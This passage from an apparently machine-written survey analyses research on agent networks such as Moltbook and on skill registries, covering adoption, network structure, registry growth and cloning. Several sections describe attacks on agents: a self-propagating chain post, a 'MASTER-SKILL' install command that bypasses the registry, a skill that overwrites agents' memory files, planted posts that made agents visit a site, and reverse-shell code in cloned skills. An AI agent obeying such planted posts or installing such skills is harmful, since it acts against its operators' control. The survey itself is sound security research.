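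Procedural posts in the smaller sample received an average of 181 comments, compared with 44 for conceptual posts. But a few posts raised the procedural average considerably. A post about a skill that turns emails into podcasts had 74,000 comments, and a warning about malicious skills had 104,000. If the keyword search counted both as procedural, they received more than half of all comments on procedural posts, and the average without them would be about 80.

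Chen and colleagues read 138 comments in five discussions. In about 17 of them (12%), agents wrote about applying or saving the advice. One agent, for example, wrote that it was saving a post to its "local learnings". This is closer to adoption than a mere mention, but nobody checked whether the agents did what they wrote, so the comments don't show that they learned anything. Another 19% of the comments were spam.

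Agents also had little of the back-and-forth that could help a reader get a procedure working. In their larger sample, Chen and colleagues found that 93% of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment. *Form Without Function* reports that 91% of authors never commented in their own discussions, so an agent stuck on a step could rarely expect an answer from the author. Interest also faded quickly, with average comments on procedural posts falling from 47.5 in the first 11 days to 2.2 in the third week.

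Links to skills were much more common than discussions of them. *Form Without Function* counts 971,325 links in posts and comments up to 9 March, 48% of which led to the ClawHub registry. Most of the links on Moltbook appeared in direct replies to posts, in a pattern that looks like automated spam. The links gave agents many chances to find the registry, but they are weak evidence that agents were recommending skills to each other or trusted the recommendations.

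The clearest examples of agents building on each other's work come from *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a month of daily observation. One agent published a warning about a weakness in a shared skill file. Within 24 hours, another agent had built and shared a tool for checking such files, and others suggested improvements. Agents also exchanged workflow patterns, including a way of testing software whose results vary from run to run.

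In the first case, the response was a new tool that dealt with the problem in the warning, which is much harder to explain as coincidence than a repeated phrase. But this is a selected example, the observers ran their own agents on these sites, and only one person coded the observations. The study also doesn't measure how often such exchanges happened or how many agents used the results.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that many agents organised their memories similarly, with one file for lasting lessons and a separate log for each day. Agents discussed and modified this arrangement, so some may have learned it from others. But the researchers acknowledge that the agents may also have started with the same default settings.

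### How often posts contain risky instructions

The same channels can carry harmful instructions, and estimates of how often they do depend on what counts as harmful. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found language that could prompt an action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. They counted any post that contained a word from their list, which included "do", "use", "run" and "should". A post asking whether agents should use more poetry would have counted, so the method is far too broad to measure how many posts were dangerous.

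Manik and Wang also found that these posts attracted a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts. They interpret this as agents regulating each other. But they identified caution by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which may be more common in discussions of commands and software. Their data don't show whether any agent followed an instruction or held back because of a warning.

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and labelled 18.3% of them harmful. Most of the harmful posts were manipulative or abusive. Only 1.48% of all posts were malicious in a technical or criminal sense, such as scams, attempts to steal passwords and requests to install untrusted skills. The 1.48% figure is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed the posts in that category.

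If 1.48% of posts are malicious, an agent that read 100 posts chosen at random would have a 77% chance of seeing at least one malicious post. The real chance depends on how the site ranks posts, and many of the malicious posts were scams unrelated to skills.

10a Labs did not measure how many agents complied. One post in its collection advertised a "MASTER-SKILL" and gave a command that would download it straight into the agent's skills folder. An agent that ran the command would have bypassed ClawHub and its install count.

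## The structure of agent networks and the part humans play in them

A post like that one starts a chain only if other agents read it, run the command and post something similar. Several research groups have mapped the contacts between agents. These maps show how far a skill could spread, but not who made the decisions, because a person may have told either agent in a contact what to do.

### Contacts on Moltbook

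Most of these maps record a link when one agent comments on another's post. A skill described in the post would spread the other way, from author to commenter. Agents that read a post without commenting leave no link, so the maps miss many exposures.

Moltbook connected almost all its active agents within a day, according to an earlier study by Williams and Ferdinand cited in Jose, Nair and Greenstadt's *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that over 97% of agents are linked to one another, directly or through other agents, and that the shortest path between two of them averages 2.91 links.

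These short paths are weak evidence of how agents influence each other, because the calculation ignores the direction of links and a few very busy accounts can connect everyone. A spam script that comments on 10,000 posts puts all their authors within two links of each other, even if it adopts nothing from them. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares the network with randomly rewired versions in which every agent keeps its number of links. The rewired versions were about as well connected as the real one.

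When one agent contacts another on Moltbook, the other seldom contacts it back. The share of links that go both ways is 19.7% in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, 2.9% in *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and 1.09% in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). For Reddit, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a range of 30–60% in *Form Without Function*. Missing data may explain part of the gap between the Moltbook figures. If a dataset contains a random tenth of all links, each link's return link has only a one-in-ten chance of being included, so a true rate of 20% would look like 2%. Li had complete threads for about 12% of the comments posted in the period.

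A skill can still spread along one-way links, but each new adopter needs readers of its own to pass it on. In *Structural Divergence*, the top 10% of agents receive nearly half of all interactions, and in the MoltNet data, 65.6% of posts have no comments. *MoltGraph* (2026) finds that 1% of agents hold about 46% of the network's "betweenness", a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. A popular agent could therefore show a skill to many others at once, but most adopters would have small audiences. This fits the small core and large periphery that Yee and Koh found. In theory, hubs help a contagion most when they also adopt things easily, and a map of comments can't show whether they do.

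The evidence on how much agents move between communities seems contradictory. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found that 33.8% of agents in five Moltbook communities posted in at least two of them, against 0.5% of users in the matching Reddit communities. But those five communities made up a much larger part of early Moltbook than of Reddit. Feng and colleagues found that 85.6% of agents took part in only one community over a full month, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that agents explore fewer communities than Reddit users do. The minority of agents active in several communities could still spread a skill between them if one recommendation is enough for another agent to adopt it.

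Agents don't usually seek each other out. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts were comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.8% came through mentions. Which agents meet therefore depends heavily on how the site fills their feeds, and changing the feeds could quickly change where a skill spreads.

### Norms and rewards

Feng and colleagues also studied whether agents adopt the habits of a group, using data on 148,000 agents from Moltbook's first month. They clustered similar posts in 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each cluster followed a recognisable norm. At least one cluster did in 130 of the communities.

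The largest example was mbc-20, a system in which agents created tokens by posting a short block of code. Such posts made up 57.2% of the dataset and 96% of posts on 9 February. The format may have passed from agent to agent, but operators who wanted tokens could also have given the same template to many agents. The code has to be identical to work, so matching wording doesn't show which of these happened.

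Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the protocol in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the protocol without receiving any token posts, so agents may have been reacting to what they had read elsewhere on the site. The researchers call this norm enforcement, but they did not test whether the complaints changed anyone's behaviour.

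They also report that rewards change what agents write. After their most upvoted post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that matched their stated personas less closely than before, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The comparison has no control group, and time alone could explain some of the fall, since similarity also declined during agents' first week of activity. An agent that started creating tokens after its most popular post would show the same drop, whatever its reason.

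The evidence that upvotes make agents post more is weaker still. Feng and colleagues measured what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share averaged about 60% for the agents with the highest reputation scores but about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking, so most of the mid-ranked agents' posts came before their most upvoted one.

### The Pilot Protocol

The Pilot Protocol gives each agent an address and encrypts its messages. Two agents can communicate only after both have accepted a connection, whereas an agent on Moltbook can receive comments without agreeing to them. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analysed the protocol's registry as it stood on 11 February 2026, when most of the protocol's agents ran OpenClaw.

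The registry listed 626 agents and 1,567 links between them, or about five links per agent. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's contacts are also linked to each other, was 0.373, 47 times the value for a random network of the same size and density. The largest connected component contained 412 agents (65.8%), compared with about 99% in a random network with five links per agent, and 66 agents had no links. Pilot's links are therefore concentrated in tight groups, and a skill that spread only along them could not reach every agent.

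Calin also claims that most of these agents found, installed and joined the protocol without human intervention, which would be a remarkable case of agents spreading a tool by their own choice. The data can't establish this because they are metadata from a single day and do not record how any agent heard of the software or what its operator had asked it to do. Calin acknowledges that people set up a minority of the agents manually and that the metadata does not distinguish these from the rest, so there is no way to check that they were a minority.

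Calin also has a stake in the protocol, as an employee of Vulture Labs, the company that develops and runs it. The paper cites someone with Calin's name as the protocol's creator.

Several details would also fit automated set-up. Agents often had links to others with neighbouring addresses, which the registry assigns in order of arrival. Calin compares this to people befriending those they happen to meet, but a script that linked each new agent to the two before it would produce the same pattern, with a clustering coefficient of about 0.5, without any agent choosing its contacts. Also, 64% of the agents had a link to themselves, and Calin names onboarding scripts as one possible reason.

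The registry had handled about 238 requests per agent since its last restart. Calin takes this as a sign of active participation, but the count includes a signal that the software sends every 30 seconds to show that an agent is still connected. An idle agent would send 238 of these signals in two hours.

### Why a post can't reveal who chose it

Installation records and operators' instructions could show whether agents on Pilot acted on their own initiative. On Moltbook, researchers usually have only the posts. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that no single post can show whether an agent wrote it on its own initiative.

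When an agent recommends a skill for reading email, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it did so unprompted or because its operator privately told it to write about that skill, in that community and at about that time. They see only the text, timing, votes and replies, which could be exactly the same in both cases. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that this problem exists wherever people can configure agents in private, and that better detection software can't solve it.

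Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish what agents do on their own from what people instruct them to do. An agent that reacts to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction was probably acting without one, although a slow reaction proves nothing. Groups of agents can also differ in measurable ways even when nobody can classify individual posts. A platform could partly resolve the question by disclosing agents' system prompts.

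Each exception has limits. An agent that reacts quickly to news may still be following an instruction, because its operator can tell it in advance to respond to any news on a topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues illustrate group differences by comparing agents with strong and weak signs of an established account, such as a verified email address. Among agents with weak signs, 52% posted only once, compared with 18% of those with strong signs. But this doesn't show which group's operators gave more detailed instructions.

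It is not possible to be certain whether an agent or its operator wrote a set of replies. An operator could dictate hundreds of them, but would more probably give the agent a personality and leave it running. As an informal test, Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes asking a copy of Claude to take part, and the comments it wrote were much like those of other agents. Posts of this kind therefore don't need a human writer, though a human did ask this agent to join.

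There may also be no sharp line between the two explanations. Goyal and colleagues describe an agent's behaviour as the combined result of its model, the site's skill file and the operator's prompt. An agent told to "find useful tools and tell others about them" can decide which tool to recommend while still following its operator's instruction.

### Posting rhythm as a clue

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate human-driven from autonomous activity. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, while people intervene at irregular times. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the intervals between posts. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

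Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group and 29.9% in between. The other agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

The human-influenced share is probably too high. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours but posts on a random half of its visits, its coefficient is about 0.7. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. Interruptions can also raise the coefficient. Li reports that Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and a single gap of that length after 20 intervals of four hours each raises the coefficient from 0 to about 1.4, unless the calculation leaves the gap out. The opposite error is also possible, because a person's script that posts the same advertisement every hour would count as autonomous.

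Li's main check on the method uses the shutdown. Operators had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But another passage contradicts this. To explain a high autonomous share over the first few days, Li writes there that scheduled agents resumed before operators came back and didn't need to be reconnected. The start and end times Li gives for the shutdown are also about 68 hours apart, not 44.

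Li then looked for the first posts on six themes that had attracted attention outside Moltbook. The first posts about AI consciousness, cryptocurrency and Crustafarianism, a joke religion about crustaceans, came from agents with irregular timing. The first post hostile to humans came from an agent in the middle group, but the theme's share of posts fell to about a seventh after the shutdown, which Li takes as a sign that it depended on people. The phrase "my human" was in Moltbook's instructions to agents. Claims of a secret language had no clear origin.

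None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence. Li could classify the first author by timing for only four of them. Since 15.3% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, four of those agents chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. The first author may also have had little effect on a theme's later popularity.

The evidence for coordinated commenting is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's main sample, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to automation, probably under one operator, although the content of the comments varied more than usual. Li also cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million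 agents. One person's decision to install a skill could therefore look like dozens of separate adoptions.

### The chain post in m/askmoltys

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for self-propagating posts in a Moltbook archive that runs to 18 March 2026. Removing the token posts left about 700,000. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to some 2,000 apparent attempts at self-propagation by about 400 authors. They then looked for related posts with the same links, the same ten-word sequences or a similar meaning.

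The most prominent case was an invitation to m/askmoltys, a community for agents to describe daily life with their humans. The post told each reader to write there, to add the full invitation to all its future posts, and to save this rule in its memory. It also explained in detail how to use Moltbook's posting commands.

When Papadopoulos and colleagues plotted each account separately, they found that seven accounts had posted at the same steady rate and produced the great majority of the traffic. The researchers think one person probably ran all seven. A few other agents followed the instructions, but they soon stopped posting when the seven accounts did. There was no sign that any of these agents had recruited another, although the total number of posts would have suggested a successful chain.

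This looks like the case in the earlier models of an advertised skill that needs constant promotion. It doesn't prove that the reproduction number was exactly zero, since a few unnoticed recruits would have barely changed the total. The search could also have missed chains that spread without an explicit request or through private messages.

Crustafarianism was a partial exception. One account again wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting for a little while after that account slowed down. The religion's installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory files with versions containing its teachings, but other agents shared the command in fewer than ten posts. Crustafarianism was also popular as a joke among people online, so some operators may have installed it themselves.

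### Whether contact changes agents lastingly

A skill can spread far only if agents keep it long enough to pass it on. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* examines whether contact has a lasting effect on what agents write. For each comment an agent made, the study tested whether the agent's next 20 posts were more similar to the post it had commented on than its previous 20 were, as they should be if the agent had taken something from that post. As a control, the study made the same comparison using random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on.

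The average change was close to zero, about the same as for the random posts. Agents did not drift towards the site's average content over time, and the most active agents changed least. The study also ranked agents by influence each day. Only a handful stood out, and they differed from day to day. Attention on Moltbook can therefore be very uneven without giving any agent a lasting following.

This is good evidence against broad changes in what agents write about but, like the study's result on votes and comments, it doesn't cover what they install. The average could also be near zero even if a few agents changed a lot, and a few may be enough to keep a skill in circulation.

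*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* seems to conflict with the change after upvotes in *MoltNet*, but it is the stronger test because it compares its results with a random baseline. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li and colleagues find that posts more typical of their community tend to score higher, by about 3% for each 0.1 rise in similarity. Votes could therefore make a community look more uniform by giving typical posts more visibility, even if no agent changes.

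### Agents or their operators

The best evidence that agents influence each other comes from a test by Zenity Labs, a security research group, which planted posts on Moltbook and recorded requests to a website it controlled. Agents visited the site after reading the posts, so a post can lead to an action that no operator planned. Other signs of influence are that a few agents joined the m/askmoltys chain and that one agent built a checking tool within a day of another's warning. Feng and colleagues also found that 13.7% of comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise, though the topic may explain some of the difference.

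All of these effects come from a single step. Visiting a website is also much easier than installing a skill and recommending it. Zenity Labs found no large-scale collaboration among agents.

The argument that people drive most of the activity is based on how much of it comes from a few accounts. Seven accounts kept the m/askmoltys chain going, and four wrote nearly a third of the comments Li collected. Jose and colleagues found a similar concentration in political propaganda, where 50 agents wrote 49% of the posts. Only 6.6% of the comments under these posts were political propaganda. But a few accounts could also dominate a network of fully independent agents, so concentration alone doesn't prove human control. It is much stronger evidence when the accounts also synchronize their posts.

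Current evidence suggests that agents sometimes act on what they read, but that people and their scripts account for much of the activity. Nobody has shown a long chain of adoption on Moltbook. How to stop a harmful skill depends on who installs it. Filtering what agents read could work if they install it on their own, but if operators install it after seeing it recommended, warnings have to reach the operators.

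More posts of the same kind won't show whether agents influence one another or similar agents gather together. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data generally can't separate the two. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each agent read, what its operator had told it, when its skill files changed and which agents share an operator.

Moltbook could then test influence directly with an experiment, by showing a post about a harmless new skill to a random half of a group of agents and comparing installations in the two halves. If 30 of the 1,000 agents shown the post installed the skill, compared with 10 of the 1,000 not shown it, the post caused about 20 installations. Giving each reader a copy of the skill with a unique identifier would show whether it spread further, because an agent that got the skill from a reader would have that reader's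 identifier in its copy. The operators' messages would show whether a person had intervened between an agent reading the post and installing the skill.

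## Growth and concentration in public skill registries

Without such an experiment, researchers mostly rely on figures that registries publish, such as the number of skills listed and the number of downloads for each skill. These figures rose steeply in early 2026, but they don't measure how skills spread between agents.

### ClawHub from March to July

Xiong and Zhang recorded ClawHub's listings on 20 March, 22 June and 14 July 2026. The June crawl overwrote most of the March records, so they reconstructed the March total. They took the 31,031 listings visible in June that dated from before the March cutoff, added skills that survived in an archive of ClawHub's files, and removed duplicates, which gave a total of 33,399. About 2,400 of these were no longer visible in June, and the total omits any skill that disappeared without being archived.

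ClawHub had 65,175 listings in June, up 95% in about three months, and 68,096 in July. But the number of new listings had peaked months earlier. Of the listings visible in June, 26,229 dated from March, about 15,000 from April, and only a fraction of the March number from May. About 4,500 of the July listings were not in the June snapshot, or roughly 200 new listings a day, compared with 850 a day in March.

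Other crawls give different totals for March. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,412 listings on 9 March, and *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) reports 26,502 collected up to 18 March. ClawHub would have had to add listings at about four times its average rate for the month to go from 26,502 to 33,399 in two days. The crawls probably missed different skills or counted them differently. Growth by June would be 146% instead of 95% if measured from 26,502.

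### How unevenly agents and people download skills

The June listings had 62.3 million downloads in total. The average was about 957 per skill, but the median was 515, because a small number of skills had very many downloads. The top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads and the top 1% received 21.36%, while the bottom half received 18.79%.

A Lorenz curve shows this kind of inequality. The skills are ranked from least to most downloaded, and the curve plots the share of all downloads that each bottom portion of the ranking received. If every skill had the same number of downloads, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. It runs from 0, when all skills have equal downloads, to almost 1, when a single skill has them all. Xiong and Zhang calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.528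 for ClawHub.

Interest in skills may be more concentrated than downloads are. In March, Hu and colleagues found that most skills had between 30 and 60 downloads, while recorded installations averaged about six per skill. Incomplete installation records could explain part of the gap, and so could programs that copy or scan the whole registry. These programs add downloads to every skill, which makes the distribution look more even. If they accounted for 200 of each skill's downloads in June, the Gini coefficient for the remaining downloads would be about 0.67.

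People can also inflate the counts deliberately. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a flaw that let attackers manipulate ClawHub's download counts, which affected the order of search results.

Links between skills are another measure of concentration. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) analysed 1.4 million skills from SkillsMP, a site that indexes skill files on GitHub, and found that 8.9% directly relied on another skill. Twenty skills received 14% of these links. A link shows that a skill's author, whether a person or an agent, built on another skill, but not that any agent ran either one.

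### No simple feature predicts which listings remain

Of the 65,175 listings in June, 63,574 (97.5%) were still there in July. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven features of a skill could predict if it would remain listed: its number of downloads, versions, files, and scripts, and whether it had any stars, more than one version, or any scripts. None was a reliable predictor.

The problem is clearest in the download counts. In pairs of one listing that remained and one that disappeared, the one that remained had more downloads about 60% of the time. Among listings created before the March cutoff, the figure was only about 32%, so more popular skills were more likely to disappear. In the original March data, it was about 40%.

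The age of the listings explains part of this. Older skills have had more time to collect downloads, and fewer of them disappeared. Between June and July, ClawHub lost 1.5% of the listings from before the March cutoff and 3.3% of the newer ones. After Xiong and Zhang adjusted for age, only the presence of scripts was still associated with a higher chance of remaining, and that association reversed among the older listings.

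A rule that protected or promoted skills based on their downloads could therefore work for one group of listings and fail for another. The test also covers only three weeks and measures only whether a listing was still visible. A skill can stay on ClawHub without anyone using it, and agents can keep using a skill after its listing is gone.

### Many permissions, few visible reviews

In June, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. Half of all listings had at least 515 downloads, so more than a quarter must have had that many downloads but no stars or comments. Many downloaders may have been programs, or people who didn't leave feedback.

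Xiong and Zhang also searched the text of the 64,324 skills they could read, looking for signs of twelve kinds of privileged access, such as running commands, using passwords or deleting files. They found at least one sign in 85.06% of these skills. Signs of running commands appeared in 58% and of network access in 57%.

A skill can be among the 85% without being dangerous. Nearly all the matches came from patterns in the text, and a web address was enough to count as a sign of network access. A skill that checks the weather, for example, can't work without the network.

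Many powerful skills also lacked feedback. Among readable skills with no stars or comments, 84% had at least one sign of privileged access, about the same share as among all readable skills. An operator who wants to know whether anyone has checked a powerful skill will usually find only the verdicts of automated scanners on its page, and these often disagree.

Outside researchers can also check less than they used to. Between March and June, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and the site stopped showing the text of comments.

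### The January surge on skills.sh

An earlier surge took place on skills.sh, a directory run by the software company Vercel. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) report in *Agent Skills* that it grew from 2,179 skills on 16 January to 40,285 on 5 February, doubling about every five days. It added 8,857 on 25 January alone.

Ling and colleagues treat the date a skill first appeared on the site as its upload date. But Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* explains that authors publish skills in their own GitHub repositories and that a skill appears on the site once people install it, so an old skill can look new. Vercel announced the directory together with its installation tool, so part of the early growth may just reflect people starting to use the tool. Because the tool installs packages that may hold many skills, one person's command could also add many listings at once.

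The number of listings in a category was also a poor guide to how often people installed each skill. Infrastructure skills, such as those for setting up servers, made up 24% of the directory and averaged 114 installations each. Web search skills made up 1.4% but averaged 1,268. There may be many infrastructure skills because they are easy to write, while a few good search skills can serve almost everyone.

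### Why the totals differ so much

SkillsMP lists far more skills than ClawHub or skills.sh because it collects them automatically from GitHub. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub directly and found even more files.

| Collection | What puts a skill in the count | Count | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | An author publishes it on the site | 68,096 | 14 July |
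| skills.sh | Someone installs it with Vercel's tool | 86,800 | 9 March |
| SkillsMP | The site finds the file on GitHub | 1,640,440 | 6 June |
| GitSkills, all files | Researchers find the file on GitHub | 3,797,117 | July |
| GitSkills, distinct files | As above, but identical files count once | 1,877,981 | July |

Duplicates account for half of the largest total. Only 0.52% of the files on SkillsMP are exact copies, so it may remove most duplicates before listing skills. That would also explain why its total is much closer to the number of distinct files on GitHub than to the number of all files there.

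The way researchers search can change a total even more. GitHub estimated that the search would return about 349,000 files, but Destefanis and colleagues retrieved more than ten times as many by splitting it into small ranges of file size. Searching can also inflate a total. In *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 775,790 records from four sites, but only 29,416 remained after they removed repeats within each site. They had searched for 110 related keywords, so the same skill probably turned up repeatedly.

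A few publishers also supply a large share of the files. *@skills* (2026) reports that 15 repositories held 51% of the 56,245 skills it collected. The two largest were collections that republish other people's work. Holzbauer and colleagues traced 13,304 of the 32,896 listings in another directory, SkillsDirectory, to a single folder in one repository. If the owner deleted that folder, the directory would lose 40% of its listings, though this might have little effect on what agents use. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 listings that already pointed to skills no longer in their repositories.

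These differences make SkillsMP's growth hard to measure. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one crawl found 15,082 skills there in December 2025 and another found 73,193 a month later. The site's own total in June was more than a hundred times the December figure. But *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later total of over two million as a fourfold increase in six months, which implies about half a million at the start. The early crawls may therefore have missed most of the site. The January crawl found skills by typing the beginnings of words into the site's search (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026).

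### Contagion, publicity or bulk generation

A registry's total counts the skills listed, not the agents that use them. It rises by a million if a program publishes a million skills that nobody installs, but doesn't change if a million agents install a skill already listed. Listing growth therefore can't be used to calculate a reproduction number. Download counts are closer to measuring adoption, but they don't show where a downloader heard of the skill.

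Publishing skills could be contagious, if people or agents start doing it after seeing others do so. New listings would then rise quickly and fall once most of those likely to publish had done so. The rise and fall in new listings on ClawHub fits this pattern, but a wave of publicity would produce much the same curve.

Publicity is the best-supported explanation for the January surge on skills.sh. OpenClaw's GitHub page gained 10,543 stars on 25 January, the day listings jumped most, and 25,432 the next day. Ling and colleagues conclude that the same wave of attention probably drove both increases. New skills on ClawHub peaked in March, too late for that burst alone to explain easily. People and agents also opened the most problem reports and proposed the most code changes in the OpenClaw project that month, so the peak in new skills may have been part of a broader rise in activity.

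Bulk generation by AI could produce sudden jumps without contagion or publicity. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a library of about 217,000 skills that a program generated from web pages, research papers and code repositories. That is over three times as many skills as ClawHub had in July. On skills.sh, some names appeared more than 100 times, which Ling and colleagues regard as consistent with reposting or automated publication. But an identical name doesn't prove a common origin. On SkillsMP, 59% of skills shared a name with another, and the contents were almost always different. Destefanis and colleagues leave open how many public skills were written by agents.

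Automated publishing probably matters less on ClawHub than on SkillsMP, though the evidence is thin. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, publishers averaged 1.7 skills each on ClawHub and 4.1 on SkillsMP. But they deliberately excluded the least popular skills, which probably include most of the mass-produced ones.

An apparent peak in new skills may instead reflect updates to old ones. The SkillsBench paper by Li and colleagues reports a record 33,692 additions on 7 April 2026 across GitHub and several marketplaces. But its dates show when someone last updated the repository, not when the skill first appeared. Correcting one spelling mistake in a repository of 10,000 old skills can move all 10,000 to that day's total.

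Timestamped installation records could help separate these explanations, but registries' fraud filters may also remove signs of agents influencing each other. Within days of launching skills.sh, Vercel found people inflating installation counts. It now looks for skills whose installations continue evenly day and night, or rise without any posts or tutorials to explain the increase. Fake installations often follow these patterns, but so might installations of a skill that agents recommend to each other in private messages. A person reviews each case before Vercel reduces a skill's count or excludes it, but would need to see the agents' messages to distinguish these recommendations from fraud.

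## Copying and revision of public skill files

Many public skills are stored in ordinary GitHub repositories, and people and agents copy them between projects without using a registry. A repository's history shows when a skill was added and how it later changed, so researchers can follow copies over time, which they can't do with registry totals.

Skills on GitHub have no package manager, so developers reuse them by copying folders, as Destefanis and colleagues point out. The copy lacks the original file's history and usually has no version number or link to its source. Reuse is better recorded in conventional software. A program that relies on someone else's library usually declares it as a dependency, and a package manager fetches a numbered version. If that version is faulty, anyone can list the public projects that declared it.

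Adopters sometimes delete what little information remains about a skill's origin. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) compared skills listed on skills.sh with copies in other GitHub repositories. Licences and authorship claims were the only content that adopters frequently deleted.

### Following copies through repository histories

Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the histories of skill files on GitHub to reconstruct 2.19 million cases in which a repository acquired a skill. When someone added ten or more skills to a repository at once, Seddik looked for an earlier repository that held at least half of the added skills that were already in circulation, and treated it as the source.

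Most repositories (64.2%) share no skill with any other. Those that do usually copy whole collections rather than single skills. A few repositories supply almost all the copies (dispersion parameter k = 0.086). GitHub stars hardly help identify them. Ranking repositories by past copying picks out four times as many later copies as ranking them by stars.

One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copies. Nobody has shown a chain nearly as long on Moltbook. But a repository can store a skill that no agent uses, and Seddik's data don't distinguish copying by people from copying by agents. The exact route the skill took between repositories is also uncertain. In 1,534 folders where an installation tool recorded the source, Seddik's method dated 94.6% of the copies to within a week but identified the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases. It usually identified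 a large collection that held the same skills instead.

### Finding copies by comparing files

Zhu and colleagues looked for copies without using histories. Their program searches for "clones", pairs of skills similar enough to suggest reuse. It splits each SKILL.md into metadata (including the description), prose and code, then compares each part with the matching part of the other file. Distinctive words get more weight. The program also compares the complete texts and their layout, such as the number of code blocks. A statistical model combines the scores into a probability that the two files are clones.

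Comparing the parts of skill files separately helps detect copying when someone has changed only some of the parts. In one pair, an author had moved all 26 code blocks of a security-testing skill into other files. The code similarity was therefore zero, but the metadata was almost identical and still named the original author.

On 300 test pairs, half of them clones, the program found 139 of the 150 clones and wrongly flagged 7 of the other pairs. A simple comparison of the complete texts found 130 and wrongly flagged 15. The 11 clones the program missed all differed greatly in both prose and code. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of clones found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.939 on this set and 0.886 on a larger, harder one.

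Zhu and colleagues then applied a strict threshold to 137,470 skills from SkillsMP. Of these, 66.8% had at least one clone, and 95.3% of the 1.06 million clone pairs linked skills from different authors. Accounts that republish other people's skills explain only part of this, since the share was still 56.1% without the ten largest accounts.

The test pairs are not enough to establish how many of the million pairs are real copies. The program scored about 5 billion pairs, so even one false alarm in 10,000 would produce 500,000 false clones, and a test with 150 unrelated pairs is too small to measure an error rate that low. Two people may also write similar skills for the same job without copying. *SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by setting its thresholds with independently written skills that do the same thing. Its program compares wording, code and the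 order of operations, and flags a pair if any of the three is unusually similar. The program reached an F1 score of 0.898 on its own benchmark, and Chen and colleagues treat its results as leads for a human reviewer.

### Clone families and the flaws they share

The size of a clone family depends heavily on how it is defined. If any two linked skills are put in the same group, the largest group in the data from Zhu and colleagues has 61,651 skills, or 45% of the sample. These are unlikely to all be versions of one skill, because two skills with little in common end up in the same group if both resemble a third. The other 10,364 groups average about three skills each. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the sample contains only 56,043 distinct skills, or one for every 2.45 files, but three-quarters of the reduction from files to distinct skills comes from counting the largest group as a single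 skill.

Grouping skills by name gives 8,405 families with at least three members, and an average of 6.5 members per family. Zhu and colleagues class 67% of the skills in these families as superseded, because another member matches or beats them in length, number of code blocks and coverage in prose. The other skill may not work better, since exhaustive documentation hardly helped agents in SkillsBench.

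Zhu and colleagues tested whether copied skills keep the flaws of the originals by searching for risky code, such as passwords written into the file or "reverse shell" commands, which give an outsider control of a computer. They found such code in 938 skills, but only 16% of the links from these skills led to a clone with the same kind of code. The share was 48% for reverse shells but 12% for passwords, perhaps because people who copy a skill have an obvious reason to replace the password.

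These percentages are not transmission rates. The comparison doesn't show which file came first, so a clone without the risky code could be a repaired copy, the clean original or an unrelated skill. Some of the 938 skills deliberately contain attack code for security testing. Even close relatives of confirmed malware usually shared only the harmless text that attackers had added their code to.

### How skills change after publication

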